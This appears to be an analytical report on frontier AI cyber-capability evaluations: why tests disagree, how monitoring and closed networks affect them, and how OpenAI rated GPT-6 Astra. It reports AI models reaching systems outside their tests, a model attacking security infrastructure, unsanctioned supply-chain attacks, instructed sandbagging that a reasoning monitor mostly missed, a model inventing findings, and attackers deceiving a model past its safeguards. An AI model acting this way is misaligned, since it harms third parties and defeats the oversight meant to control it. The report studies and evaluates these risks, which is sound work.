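The second change is live monitoring. In July, general security monitoring detected the agents' activity only after it had begun. AISI committed to monitoring designed for the evaluation, which can flag or block an action outside the agreed limits as it happens. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, making the same point: "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

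How well this works depends on the monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of its three main incidents, its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks which machines the model is contacting should be less prone to this error.

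Third, AISI redesigned the tests. Evaluators must now assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and restrict in advance what it could do if it tried. They also check that each task has correct instructions and can be solved by the intended route. Later in October, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Other governments have adopted the same principle. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns organizations not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to limit what an agent can access, give it credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

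### What closing the network does to the results

A real attacker can look up documentation, download a tool, rent a server or write to an employee. A model tested without internet access can do none of these, so the test is safer but probably underestimates what the model could do in a real attack. The error may be small if the model is searching source code it already has, but large if it is attacking a company whose weakest point is its staff.

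Evaluators can make a test on a closed network somewhat more realistic by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside it. But they have to guess what the model will need, and a strong model may need something they didn't anticipate. They can also add simulated employees, but a model that deceives a simulated person may not be able to deceive a real one.

A closed network helps measurement by stopping a model from looking up answers or finding what an earlier run left behind. A week before the July incident came to light, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A closed network can't prevent every kind of cheating, since some kinds don't need the internet.

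Live monitoring also affects the score, because testers have to decide how to count the runs they stopped. Suppose a monitor stopped nine of 43 runs, and the model succeeded in 17 of the other 34. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 40%, and leaving them out gives 50%. If all nine would have succeeded by permitted means, the true rate would be 60%. Leaving them out can bias the rate because they aren't a random sample, and they could be the runs in which the model was most persistent or most stuck. A published result is much easier to interpret if it includes the number of stopped runs.

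The new check that every task has an intended solution is the hardest to combine with realism, because an attacker who targets a real company has no guarantee that a way in exists. Zero Energy has no planted route, and many of FrontierCyber's challenges have no known solution, which is a large part of their value. But if AISI is right that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, models are also most likely to look for a way out of the test environment in these tests, which therefore need the strictest isolation.

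## Why do the methods disagree?

Each method leaves out something different, so two careful tests can support opposite conclusions. This happened publicly in four cases from 2025 and 2026. Differences in who or what took the test partly explain most of these conflicts.

### RAND's challenges, with people and with an agent

In RAND's human trial, almost no one finished the harder attack chains, with or without a 2025 chatbot. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues reported that the models solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the whole set cost less than $20 in usage fees. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person supervising did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding.

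The two reports came out four weeks apart and give very different impressions. In May 2026, Aguirre and colleagues found limited evidence that AI helped people complete a whole attack. In June, four of the same researchers concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025.

Three things had changed in between. The models were newer, an agent had replaced the chat window, and participants no longer did the work.

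Newer models could explain much of the difference. The trial's models dated from August 2025 or earlier, while RAND describes the retest as reflecting capabilities in April 2026. AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length of expert work that models can do reliably would grow by a factor of about 3.3 in eight months, for example from one hour to more than three.

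The agent probably mattered as well. A chatbot user has to run each suggested command, copy back the output and notice when something useful appears, whereas an agent does all of this itself. At the university hacking competition that Tang and colleagues studied, the best agent would have placed second. Participants had access to the same models, so newer models can't explain that result. But the agent also worked without a participant, so we can't tell from the competition how much of the difference came from using an agent and how much from removing the person.

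Yu and colleagues' trial comes closer to isolating the effect of the person, because everyone with AI used the same agent. The agent alone scored higher than its average user, but most of the people using it got further into the network, so removing the person can help or hurt. On RAND's challenges, the agent evidently didn't need human help.

Researchers would need more groups to separate the three effects. Comparing novices who use a 2026 chatbot with those in the original trial would show how much newer models add. A second group of novices using a 2026 agent would show how much the agent adds over the chatbot. Running the agent alone would then show how much people improve or worsen its results.

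In RAND's retest, researchers operated the agent, and there were no participants or control group. The retest shows that the models could solve the challenges, but it can't measure uplift or how often a novice would succeed with the models' help.

The original trial offers a rough baseline, since almost nobody without AI finished the harder chains. As a hypothetical example, if only half of novices managed to install and start the agent, and it then succeeded 80% of the time, about 40% of all novices would finish. Even a trial with 40 people per group would easily detect a gain that large. Novices would have to be very bad at using the agent for the uplift to disappear.

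The retest also had a small flaw. One model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so its result understates the time and money the same work would take from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues conclude from this that an organization that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may make the next one quicker and cheaper.

They also think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This goes further than the retest showed, because nobody was defending its targets. The two reports barely contradict each other, since the trial described what people got from the chatbots of 2025 and the retest described what an agent could do by itself the following spring. It is still unknown how much of the agent's ability a real novice would manage to use.

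### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier models at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe.

The sceptics had good data from AISI's suite, which has 95 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the gap as within the margin of error. Yet Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three.

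Part of the confusion arose because the name "Mythos Preview" referred to two versions, an early internal checkpoint and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April. Testers had run some of the benchmarks on the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI therefore thinks the sceptics weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing a weaker model than the one the partners were using.

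AISI's ranges show the same pattern. On The Last Ones, the earlier checkpoint did no better than GPT-5.5, while the newer one succeeded twice as often. AISI later reported that the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 failed all ten of its attempts on that range. If it had matched the newer checkpoint's 30% success rate, the chance of ten failures would have been less than 3%.

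Ten attempts per model are still weak evidence. But Epoch's index also puts the newer checkpoint ahead, and it excludes the Cooling Tower completions because AISI had not published the average number of steps, which Epoch needed for its calculation. The completions therefore add to the evidence from the index.

Saturation hid Mythos Preview's lead on some older benchmarks. Epoch uses a curve to convert a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. If the curve's steepness is 1 and one model's ability is one unit higher than another's, the two score 73% and 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches the weaker model. On a benchmark four units easier, they score 99.3% and 98.2%, and a few faulty tasks could reverse the order. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, so those tests could not measure how far ahead it was. The gap became visible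 once researchers released harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Saturation can't explain the result on AISI's expert tasks, because both models scored around 70% and had room to improve. The use of the earlier checkpoint is a more likely explanation.

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of whole attacks, also left plenty of room for higher scores. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic figures cited by Epoch. The comparison covers only Anthropic's models, so it supports the claim of a large improvement but doesn't resolve the disagreement about GPT-5.5.

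The computing budget for each attempt complicates the comparison. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A weaker model can therefore match a stronger one that has a smaller budget.

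The second is the total amount of searching, which matters most for vulnerability discovery. Reported vulnerabilities spiked after Mythos Preview's release, but Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners free use at the same time, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the spending on searches.

There is also some evidence that less capable models could have found some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that certain small open models can identify some of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, particularly if someone has already selected the right piece of code. AISLE's claim doesn't show that a small model could have done the whole search, but it is a reason not to attribute every finding to a large increase in ability.

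Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits probably also made it more useful for finding vulnerabilities. A model that can build a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. Benchmarks are meant to test the two skills separately, but in this work skill at writing exploits also helped with finding vulnerabilities.

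The dispute over exploit development is largely settled. The April version was well ahead of GPT-5.5, and the results that suggested otherwise came mostly from an earlier version or from tests that were too easy. The disagreement over discovery remains because the partners had both a new model and a great deal of new funding, which makes it hard to tell how much of their results came from the model.

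The sceptics' other argument, that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe, is weaker. The lack of a catastrophe is poor evidence about what the model can do, because most people could use it only through OpenAI's safeguards and attackers need time to adopt a new tool.

### Sonnet 4.5 and the espionage campaign

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model's cyber scores had improved but that it still failed the hardest challenges. It also cites feedback from red-teamers, which suggested that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations".

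Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work. Some commentators concluded that the red-teamers had been wrong.

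The two documents almost certainly concern different models, because the attackers in the November report appear to have used one older than Sonnet 4.5. The report names Claude Code but no model version. However, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating it and banning the accounts, all before it released Sonnet 4.5.

That removes the literal contradiction but doesn't help the red-teamers' case much. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders*, published on 3 October 2025, described Sonnet 4.5 as matching or exceeding Opus 4.1, Anthropic's leading model two months earlier, at finding vulnerabilities and in other cyber skills. If an older model could do most of the work in a real campaign, Sonnet 4.5 presumably could have too.

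The word "advanced" causes less difficulty. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional testers also use, and what they built themselves connected those tools to the model. Anthropic calls the operation highly sophisticated, but attributes the sophistication to this integration. A model could therefore be incapable of technically advanced attacks, as the red-teamers thought, and still be very useful in a campaign that didn't need them.

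"Mostly autonomous" is harder to reconcile with the 80–90% figure. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, extracting data from a database took the model two to six hours and the person five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did only about 3–5% of the work in these examples, which most readers would call mostly autonomous.

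But the share of the work a model does is a poor measure of its autonomy. The operators chose the targets and approved the decisive steps, which were moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen passwords and choosing which data to take. Without the operators, the campaign might have stalled or pursued worthless information. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so its claims needed careful checking. Anthropic considers these false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A red-teamer who left the same model alone and watched it try to use an invented password would reasonably report that it couldn't run an operation by itself.

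The attackers also put a lot of work into elicitation. Their framework divided the campaign among several copies of the model, tracked what each had found and carried the results from one session to the next. They also misled the model about the purpose of the work. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, by contrast, describes an internal set of challenges that each require the model to find a secret flag. Such challenges test individual skills well, but they don't show what a skilled team could achieve by organizing many copies of a model to work around its weaknesses.

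Success also meant different things to testers and attackers. If "a handful" was four, the attackers succeeded against about 13% of their targets. A model with a 13% chance against each of five test networks would fail on all five about half the time, and testers might well conclude that it couldn't do the task. For the attackers, a few successes against valuable targets probably made the campaign worthwhile.

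The evidence about the campaign is also limited, because Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude. It inferred the AI's share of the work partly from the speed and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, and outsiders can't check the estimate. The campaign also had no control group. A well-resourced state group could presumably have broken into some of these organizations without AI, so the case shows that AI can do much of the work, but not how many intrusions it made possible. Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now do the same is an inference, since this group was experienced and well resourced.

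The two statements concern different models and partly different meanings of "autonomous", so neither disproves the other. Still, the red-teamers' judgement was a bad guide to the risk. A reader of the system card could easily have concluded that serious use of AI in attacks was still some time away, when Anthropic had already detected such a campaign.

### Tests and observed attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which warns that AI agents are being used to attack known weaknesses more quickly. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as seeing "a marked rise" since September, with incidents in several sectors. The attackers combined frameworks originally meant for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

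The agency credited these frameworks with speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low cost. It also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that security best practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

A week later, AISI published the Zero Energy results, in which models broke into a carefully secured network with no planted route and did original security research on the way. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Together, the two NCSC posts raise the question of why models that can do this in a test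 were used only for familiar attacks in the real world.

The methods disagree partly because the attackers mostly had different models from the testers. AISI tested two of the strongest models available, with their cyber safeguards off. The criminals in the NCSC's first post used open models, which trail the best closed ones by several months, or bought access to commercial models through resellers. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. If so, the attacks observed in autumn 2026 reflect roughly what the best models could do in the spring.

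Attackers also have no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. The accidental break-ins during developers' and AISI's own tests support this explanation. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models that reached real systems over the summer used basic means, such as exposed credentials. Some of these models could do much harder things. The lack of novel attacks is therefore weak evidence that the models can't carry them out.

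The NCSC's evidence may add a bias in the same direction, because defenders are less likely to notice stealthy attacks. If, for example, they noticed 80% of noisy attacks and 10% of stealthy ones, and attackers carried out equal numbers of each, about eight in nine of the attacks they noticed would be noisy. An agency that relies largely on reported incidents will therefore learn less about stealthy attacks, even though these are the more worrying kind.

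CyberScoop describes less familiar activity from a company report on the misuse of Claude. Chinese-speaking operators, some of them undergraduates, ran vulnerability research around the clock, and one of their projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. In a breach linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the intruders obtained access tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours.

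This may be consistent with the NCSC's account. A company that can examine how people use a model may see research that never becomes an attack, while the NCSC hears from organizations after an incident. The findings were also only "possible" zero-days, and experience with curl suggests that maintainers would reject some of them. Still, the report suggests that "not novel" describes what the NCSC had seen rather than everything attackers were doing.

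The NCSC's statements from earlier in the autumn also seem to conflict with its November warning. In late September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities vendors were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, beginning in September.

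Both statements can be true because they are about different things. The earlier one compares exploitation with the surge in newly discovered flaws, and the later one is about the number of attacks that use AI, mostly on already known weaknesses. Organizations also need time to notice, investigate and report an intrusion, so a rise that began in September might be hard to see in early November and clear by the end of the month.

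This delay matters when checking test results against real-world events. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and defenders felt its effects first. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed out in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Someone who looked only at attacks over the summer might have concluded that the tests had overstated the model's capability.

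The tests leave out defenders' use of AI, which could make them overstate the danger. But the NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that automated defences would struggle to keep pace. This is a forecast, but it suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume defenders' gains from AI will cancel out attackers' gains.

The NCSC doesn't treat Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. KBY Technologies quotes AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". These positions are compatible, since the tests indicate what attackers may soon be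 able to do and the incidents show what they have found worth doing so far. Neither kind of evidence measures how quickly attackers will start doing what the tests suggest is possible.

### Where the differences came from

The table sets out what differed in each case. A dash means that the difference played little or no known part.

| Source of disagreement | RAND's challenges | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.5 and the campaign | Tests and observed attacks |
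|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject tested | People with chatbots; an agent almost alone | An early checkpoint; the stronger April version | Sonnet 4.5; an unnamed, probably older model with human operators | The strongest models; criminals with open or resold models |
| Task | – | Easier benchmarks; harder benchmarks and whole networks | Set challenges; about 30 real organizations | One secured network; whichever targets were easiest |
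| Elicitation | Chat; an agent that runs commands | Different token budgets and amounts of searching | Testers' set-up; a framework built for the campaign | Large budgets; ready-made frameworks |
| Safeguards | Refusals slowed half of the people with AI | – | Attackers misled the model | Off in the tests; weak or easily removed in open models |
| Date | Models from 2025; models from 2026 | Older tests; tests released after the model | An older model in the campaign | Attackers' open models some months behind |
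| Success criterion | Share of people who finished; whether the agent could solve each challenge | Scores near the maximum; attacks completed | Testers' opinion of autonomy; a few valuable intrusions | Full control of the network; any worthwhile breach |

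## How is the evidence combined into a decision?

When tests disagree, a developer has to decide whether its model has reached a threshold, and no formula can make that decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes current best practice as judging all the evidence together. One evaluation is unlikely to settle the question, and the Forum considers it unclear which combination would. Help Net Security reports that AISI's researchers have also cautioned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

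### Judging the evidence as a whole

Extra tests add the most evidence when they are independent of one another. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% estimate that a model is above a threshold, and a good test result is four times as likely if the model is above it as if it is not. One good result raises the estimate to 50%, and three independent good results raise it to about 94%. But if all three tests measure the same skill, or the model has seen the answers to all of them, the estimate should stay close to 50%. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test exploit development on flaws that were already public, so doing well on both is weaker evidence than doing well on two unrelated tests.

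Averaging successes and failures would also be a mistake, because a model that fails against nine hardened systems and breaks into a tenth is still capable of breaking into a hardened system. The nine failures matter more if the threshold requires success against "many" systems, or if the question is how often an attacker would succeed.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by planning before they test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends threat modelling, in which a developer writes down specific scenarios, including the attacker, the steps and how much damage would follow. The developer can then link each scenario to the relevant tests. Without this step, it may collect many scores that have little to do with the harm it is worried about.

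### Bottleneck assessments

A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model helps with the steps that stop most attackers. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a beginner has a 90% chance of completing one, an 80% chance of completing another and a 5% chance of completing the hardest. The beginner's chance of completing the whole attack is 3.6%. A model that made success certain on the two easier steps would raise this only to 5%. A model that instead raised the chance of completing the hardest step to 50% would raise the overall chance to 36%.

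The Frontier Model Forum lists five bottleneck tasks, from planning an attack, which the model assists with, to attacking a hardened target, which it does alone. For the other three, the model can either assist or act alone. Developers can therefore use the list for both uplift and autonomy thresholds, though each type of threshold needs its own evidence. The Forum advises developers to consider the five abilities together because they may add to one another's risk.

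Bottleneck assessments can miss small gains spread over many people. Suppose that 10,000 novices each attempt an attack, and that a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. About ten more attacks would succeed, but the gain would look small in a test of any single user, and no human uplift trial of realistic size could detect it. The Forum lists as an open question whether thresholds should concern the combined effect on many novices or the help that one attacker gets with a large attack.

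### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company reaches such a judgement in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. It was still running benchmarks, but it acted at once:

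- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- It began monitoring all agentic uses of the model for risky actions, including in training and evaluation.
- It said that government agencies and selected AI safety organizations would test the model.

"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than "has reached", and it is the better standard for deciding when to apply safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the "Critical" level even during development. Waiting for proof would have left the model less protected while the company was still finding out how dangerous it was, whereas a false alarm would have caused some delay.

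On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can either develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems or carry out novel attacks from start to finish when given a general goal. The table shows which of these capabilities each main piece of evidence concerns.

| Evidence | Result for Astra | What it bears on |
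|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | 100% and 42.4% | Exploit development, with flaws that were already known |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 challenges, nearly all based on zero-days | Zero-day exploits |
| Expert-led exercises | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Zero-day exploits for hardened systems |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges | Attacks on real systems, some through zero-days |
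| CyScenarioBench | 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once, with an average success rate of 59% | Whole attacks |
| Zero Energy (published after release) | All 11 completed runs | Whole attacks |

OpenAI's explanation of its finding follows the wording about zero-days, and the expert-led exercises support it most directly. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on many benchmark tasks, which makes it less likely that the two successful exercises were flukes. Irregular's tests added an outside assessment and a wider range of targets.

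OpenAI lists no human uplift trial among the cyber evidence in Astra's system card. Neither condition for "Critical" mentions helping people, so the rating did not strictly need such a trial. But when OpenAI assessed the risk of releasing Astra, it asked whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires. These are questions about uplift, and OpenAI answered them without a published comparison of people working with and without the model.

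### A conflicting result from outside

The hardest evidence to fit with the rating came from Irregular, which saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition requires exploits for "hardened" systems, and the company reported two such exploits in its own exercises. The system card includes Irregular's finding but doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed it.

Different test conditions could account for some of the conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it in environments without public internet access. The choice of targets also matters. In Irregular's tests, one of Astra's zero-days let it run code through a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the attack would not have taken over an ordinary copy of the browser. In OpenAI's exercise, Astra did escape the sandbox.

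Irregular's difficulty ratings are also uncertain. Astra solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, so the ratings did not fully match its success rates. It failed all seven Elite challenges, but a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

OpenAI was probably right to give its own successes more weight than Irregular's failures, because a success shows that the model has an ability, while a failure may only reflect how the test was set up. The successes show that Astra can attack some hardened systems but leave open whether it can attack "many", and OpenAI has not published how many systems would count as "many".

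AISI's Zero Energy result appeared on 1 December, and AISI said it supported the "Critical" rating. It strengthened the case where the September evidence was thinner. The models received only a general goal and had to find their own way through a secured network, which resembles the condition about whole attacks more than the one about zero-days. The result could not have influenced Astra's release, which had happened almost three months earlier.

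OpenAI had also rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "Critical" in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). AISI tested Astra on the range but not Sol, so its support does not cover every model with the rating.

### From a rating to a release

A model rated "Critical" can still be released if its safeguards are judged good enough. For Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership made the decision. They used an internal report on the safeguards. Only a summary is public, because the full report could help attackers.

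The company considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions of dollars. It considered both that a malicious user could misuse Astra and that the model could take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI relied on refusals, monitoring and restricted access to guard against misuse. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, and members of Daybreak Blue would follow. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that, because of such protections, the later range result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

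The published evidence on unauthorized actions conflicts. After agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

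Both results may be correct, since a model can behave well in some situations and badly in others. OpenAI had already added a note to the system card on 9 September saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. But the launch announcement described Astra as better than Sol in this respect, and an outside test published 25 days after release suggested the opposite.

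Astra also makes it harder to trust future findings that a model is below a threshold, because a low score is weaker evidence of low capability when the model can hide its ability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms by choice.

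### Other standards of proof

OpenAI used a more explicit method for biology in the same system card. It compared Astra's scores on four tests with "indicative thresholds", most of them taken from human experts' performance. It counted refusals as successes, so that a cautious model would not look incapable.

| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
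|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four biology tests, though it would have passed only two on raw scores. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology as a precaution. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests it passed may be saturated, and says further trials in real laboratories could change the conclusion. Readers can see this reasoning and disagree with it. But the card gives no comparable pass marks for the cyber tests, so nobody outside the company can tell what score on ExploitGym, for example, would have counted against a "Critical" rating.

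A fixed pass mark can become meaningless once models saturate the test, and OpenAI has replaced most of its cyber tests since it last relied on them for the "High" level. A pass mark is also a poor fit for expert-led exercises on a handful of targets.

Other developers would have to weigh the same evidence differently because their thresholds differ. As recorded by the Frontier Model Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is reached if a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Even with proof that a model can attack a browser by itself, Google would still need to judge how many attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do. Anthropic's July policy also leaves much to judgement because it doesn't specify in detail which evaluations would be decisive.

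### Estimating risk in money

Expected harm is hard to judge from a list of test scores. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to calculate it. They object to the usual practice of requiring a set of protections when a test result passes some level, because nobody has measured the risk itself and so nobody can say how much the protections reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

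The researchers built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimated every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they asked how each would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real bug bounties.

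One of the nine models concerns ransomware, in which attackers lock an organization's data and demand payment. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | × 1.4 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | × 1.2 |
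| Expected annual damage | $50 million | $151 million | × 3.0 |

The expected damage triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. A developer that looked only at the chance of success would have seen it rise by two percentage points.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose each of the four changes could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the true increase is probably between 1.3 and 6.8 times. If they all go in the same direction, perhaps because one expert is too impressed by AI in general, the range runs from 0.6 times, which would mean that AI had reduced the damage, to 15 times.

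Murray and colleagues handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from an expert's range and combines the values. They run the simulation separately for each expert and pool the results, so the final range reflects the disagreement between experts.

Nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for one of the attacks, discussed their differences and then estimated again. For the full set of attacks, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed closely with the human experts on the chances of success. But they often predicted much less uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, and they were more confident, especially about very capable AI. This is worrying because estimates that are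 too low and too certain would make a model look safer than it is.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the estimated damage, and AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks increased it considerably more. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can pinpoint their disagreements.

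AI models had essentially saturated Cybench by June 2026, so a risk model that relies on it can hardly distinguish Claude Mythos Preview from GPT-6 Astra. The method would need new estimates for harder tests, and experts disagreed most about uplift from AI models that could do the hardest tasks.

### Capability is not risk

Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argued in 2025 that capability scores do not measure risk unless there is also evidence that attackers will adopt the model and do serious damage with it. A model may be excellent at exploiting browsers, but criminals who make enough money from stolen passwords may have no reason to use it for that. Models with the same score could therefore increase harm greatly or hardly at all.

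Swanda is also one of Murray's co-authors, and the risk models partly answer this objection. The numbers of attackers and attempts represent adoption, and the damage per successful attempt represents impact. But the experts mostly had to infer these factors from benchmark scores, and their estimates varied far more for them than for the chances of success. The models therefore have a place for evidence about adoption and impact, but they provide little of it.

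Some of that evidence now exists. The NCSC's reports from autumn 2026 describe which AI tools attackers use and which weaknesses they attack. Data like these could replace some of the guesses, but they arrive only after attackers have adopted a model, which is too late for a developer deciding whether to release it. Capability scores give an early warning for that decision, and the objection is strongest against treating them as a forecast of damage.

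### Who should judge?

Astra's developer made the rating, chose most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. There are good reasons for a developer to make at least the rating. It has the model months before anyone else, including versions without safeguards, and can test it during training. OpenAI made a public announcement within days of its first worrying results. An outside body that had to arrange access could hardly have acted that quickly.

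The developer profits from a release, so it has a reason to understate its model's capability. It also wrote the threshold, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same weeks that it was assessing Astra. A company could instead exaggerate the capability, since a reputation for having the most powerful model attracts customers.

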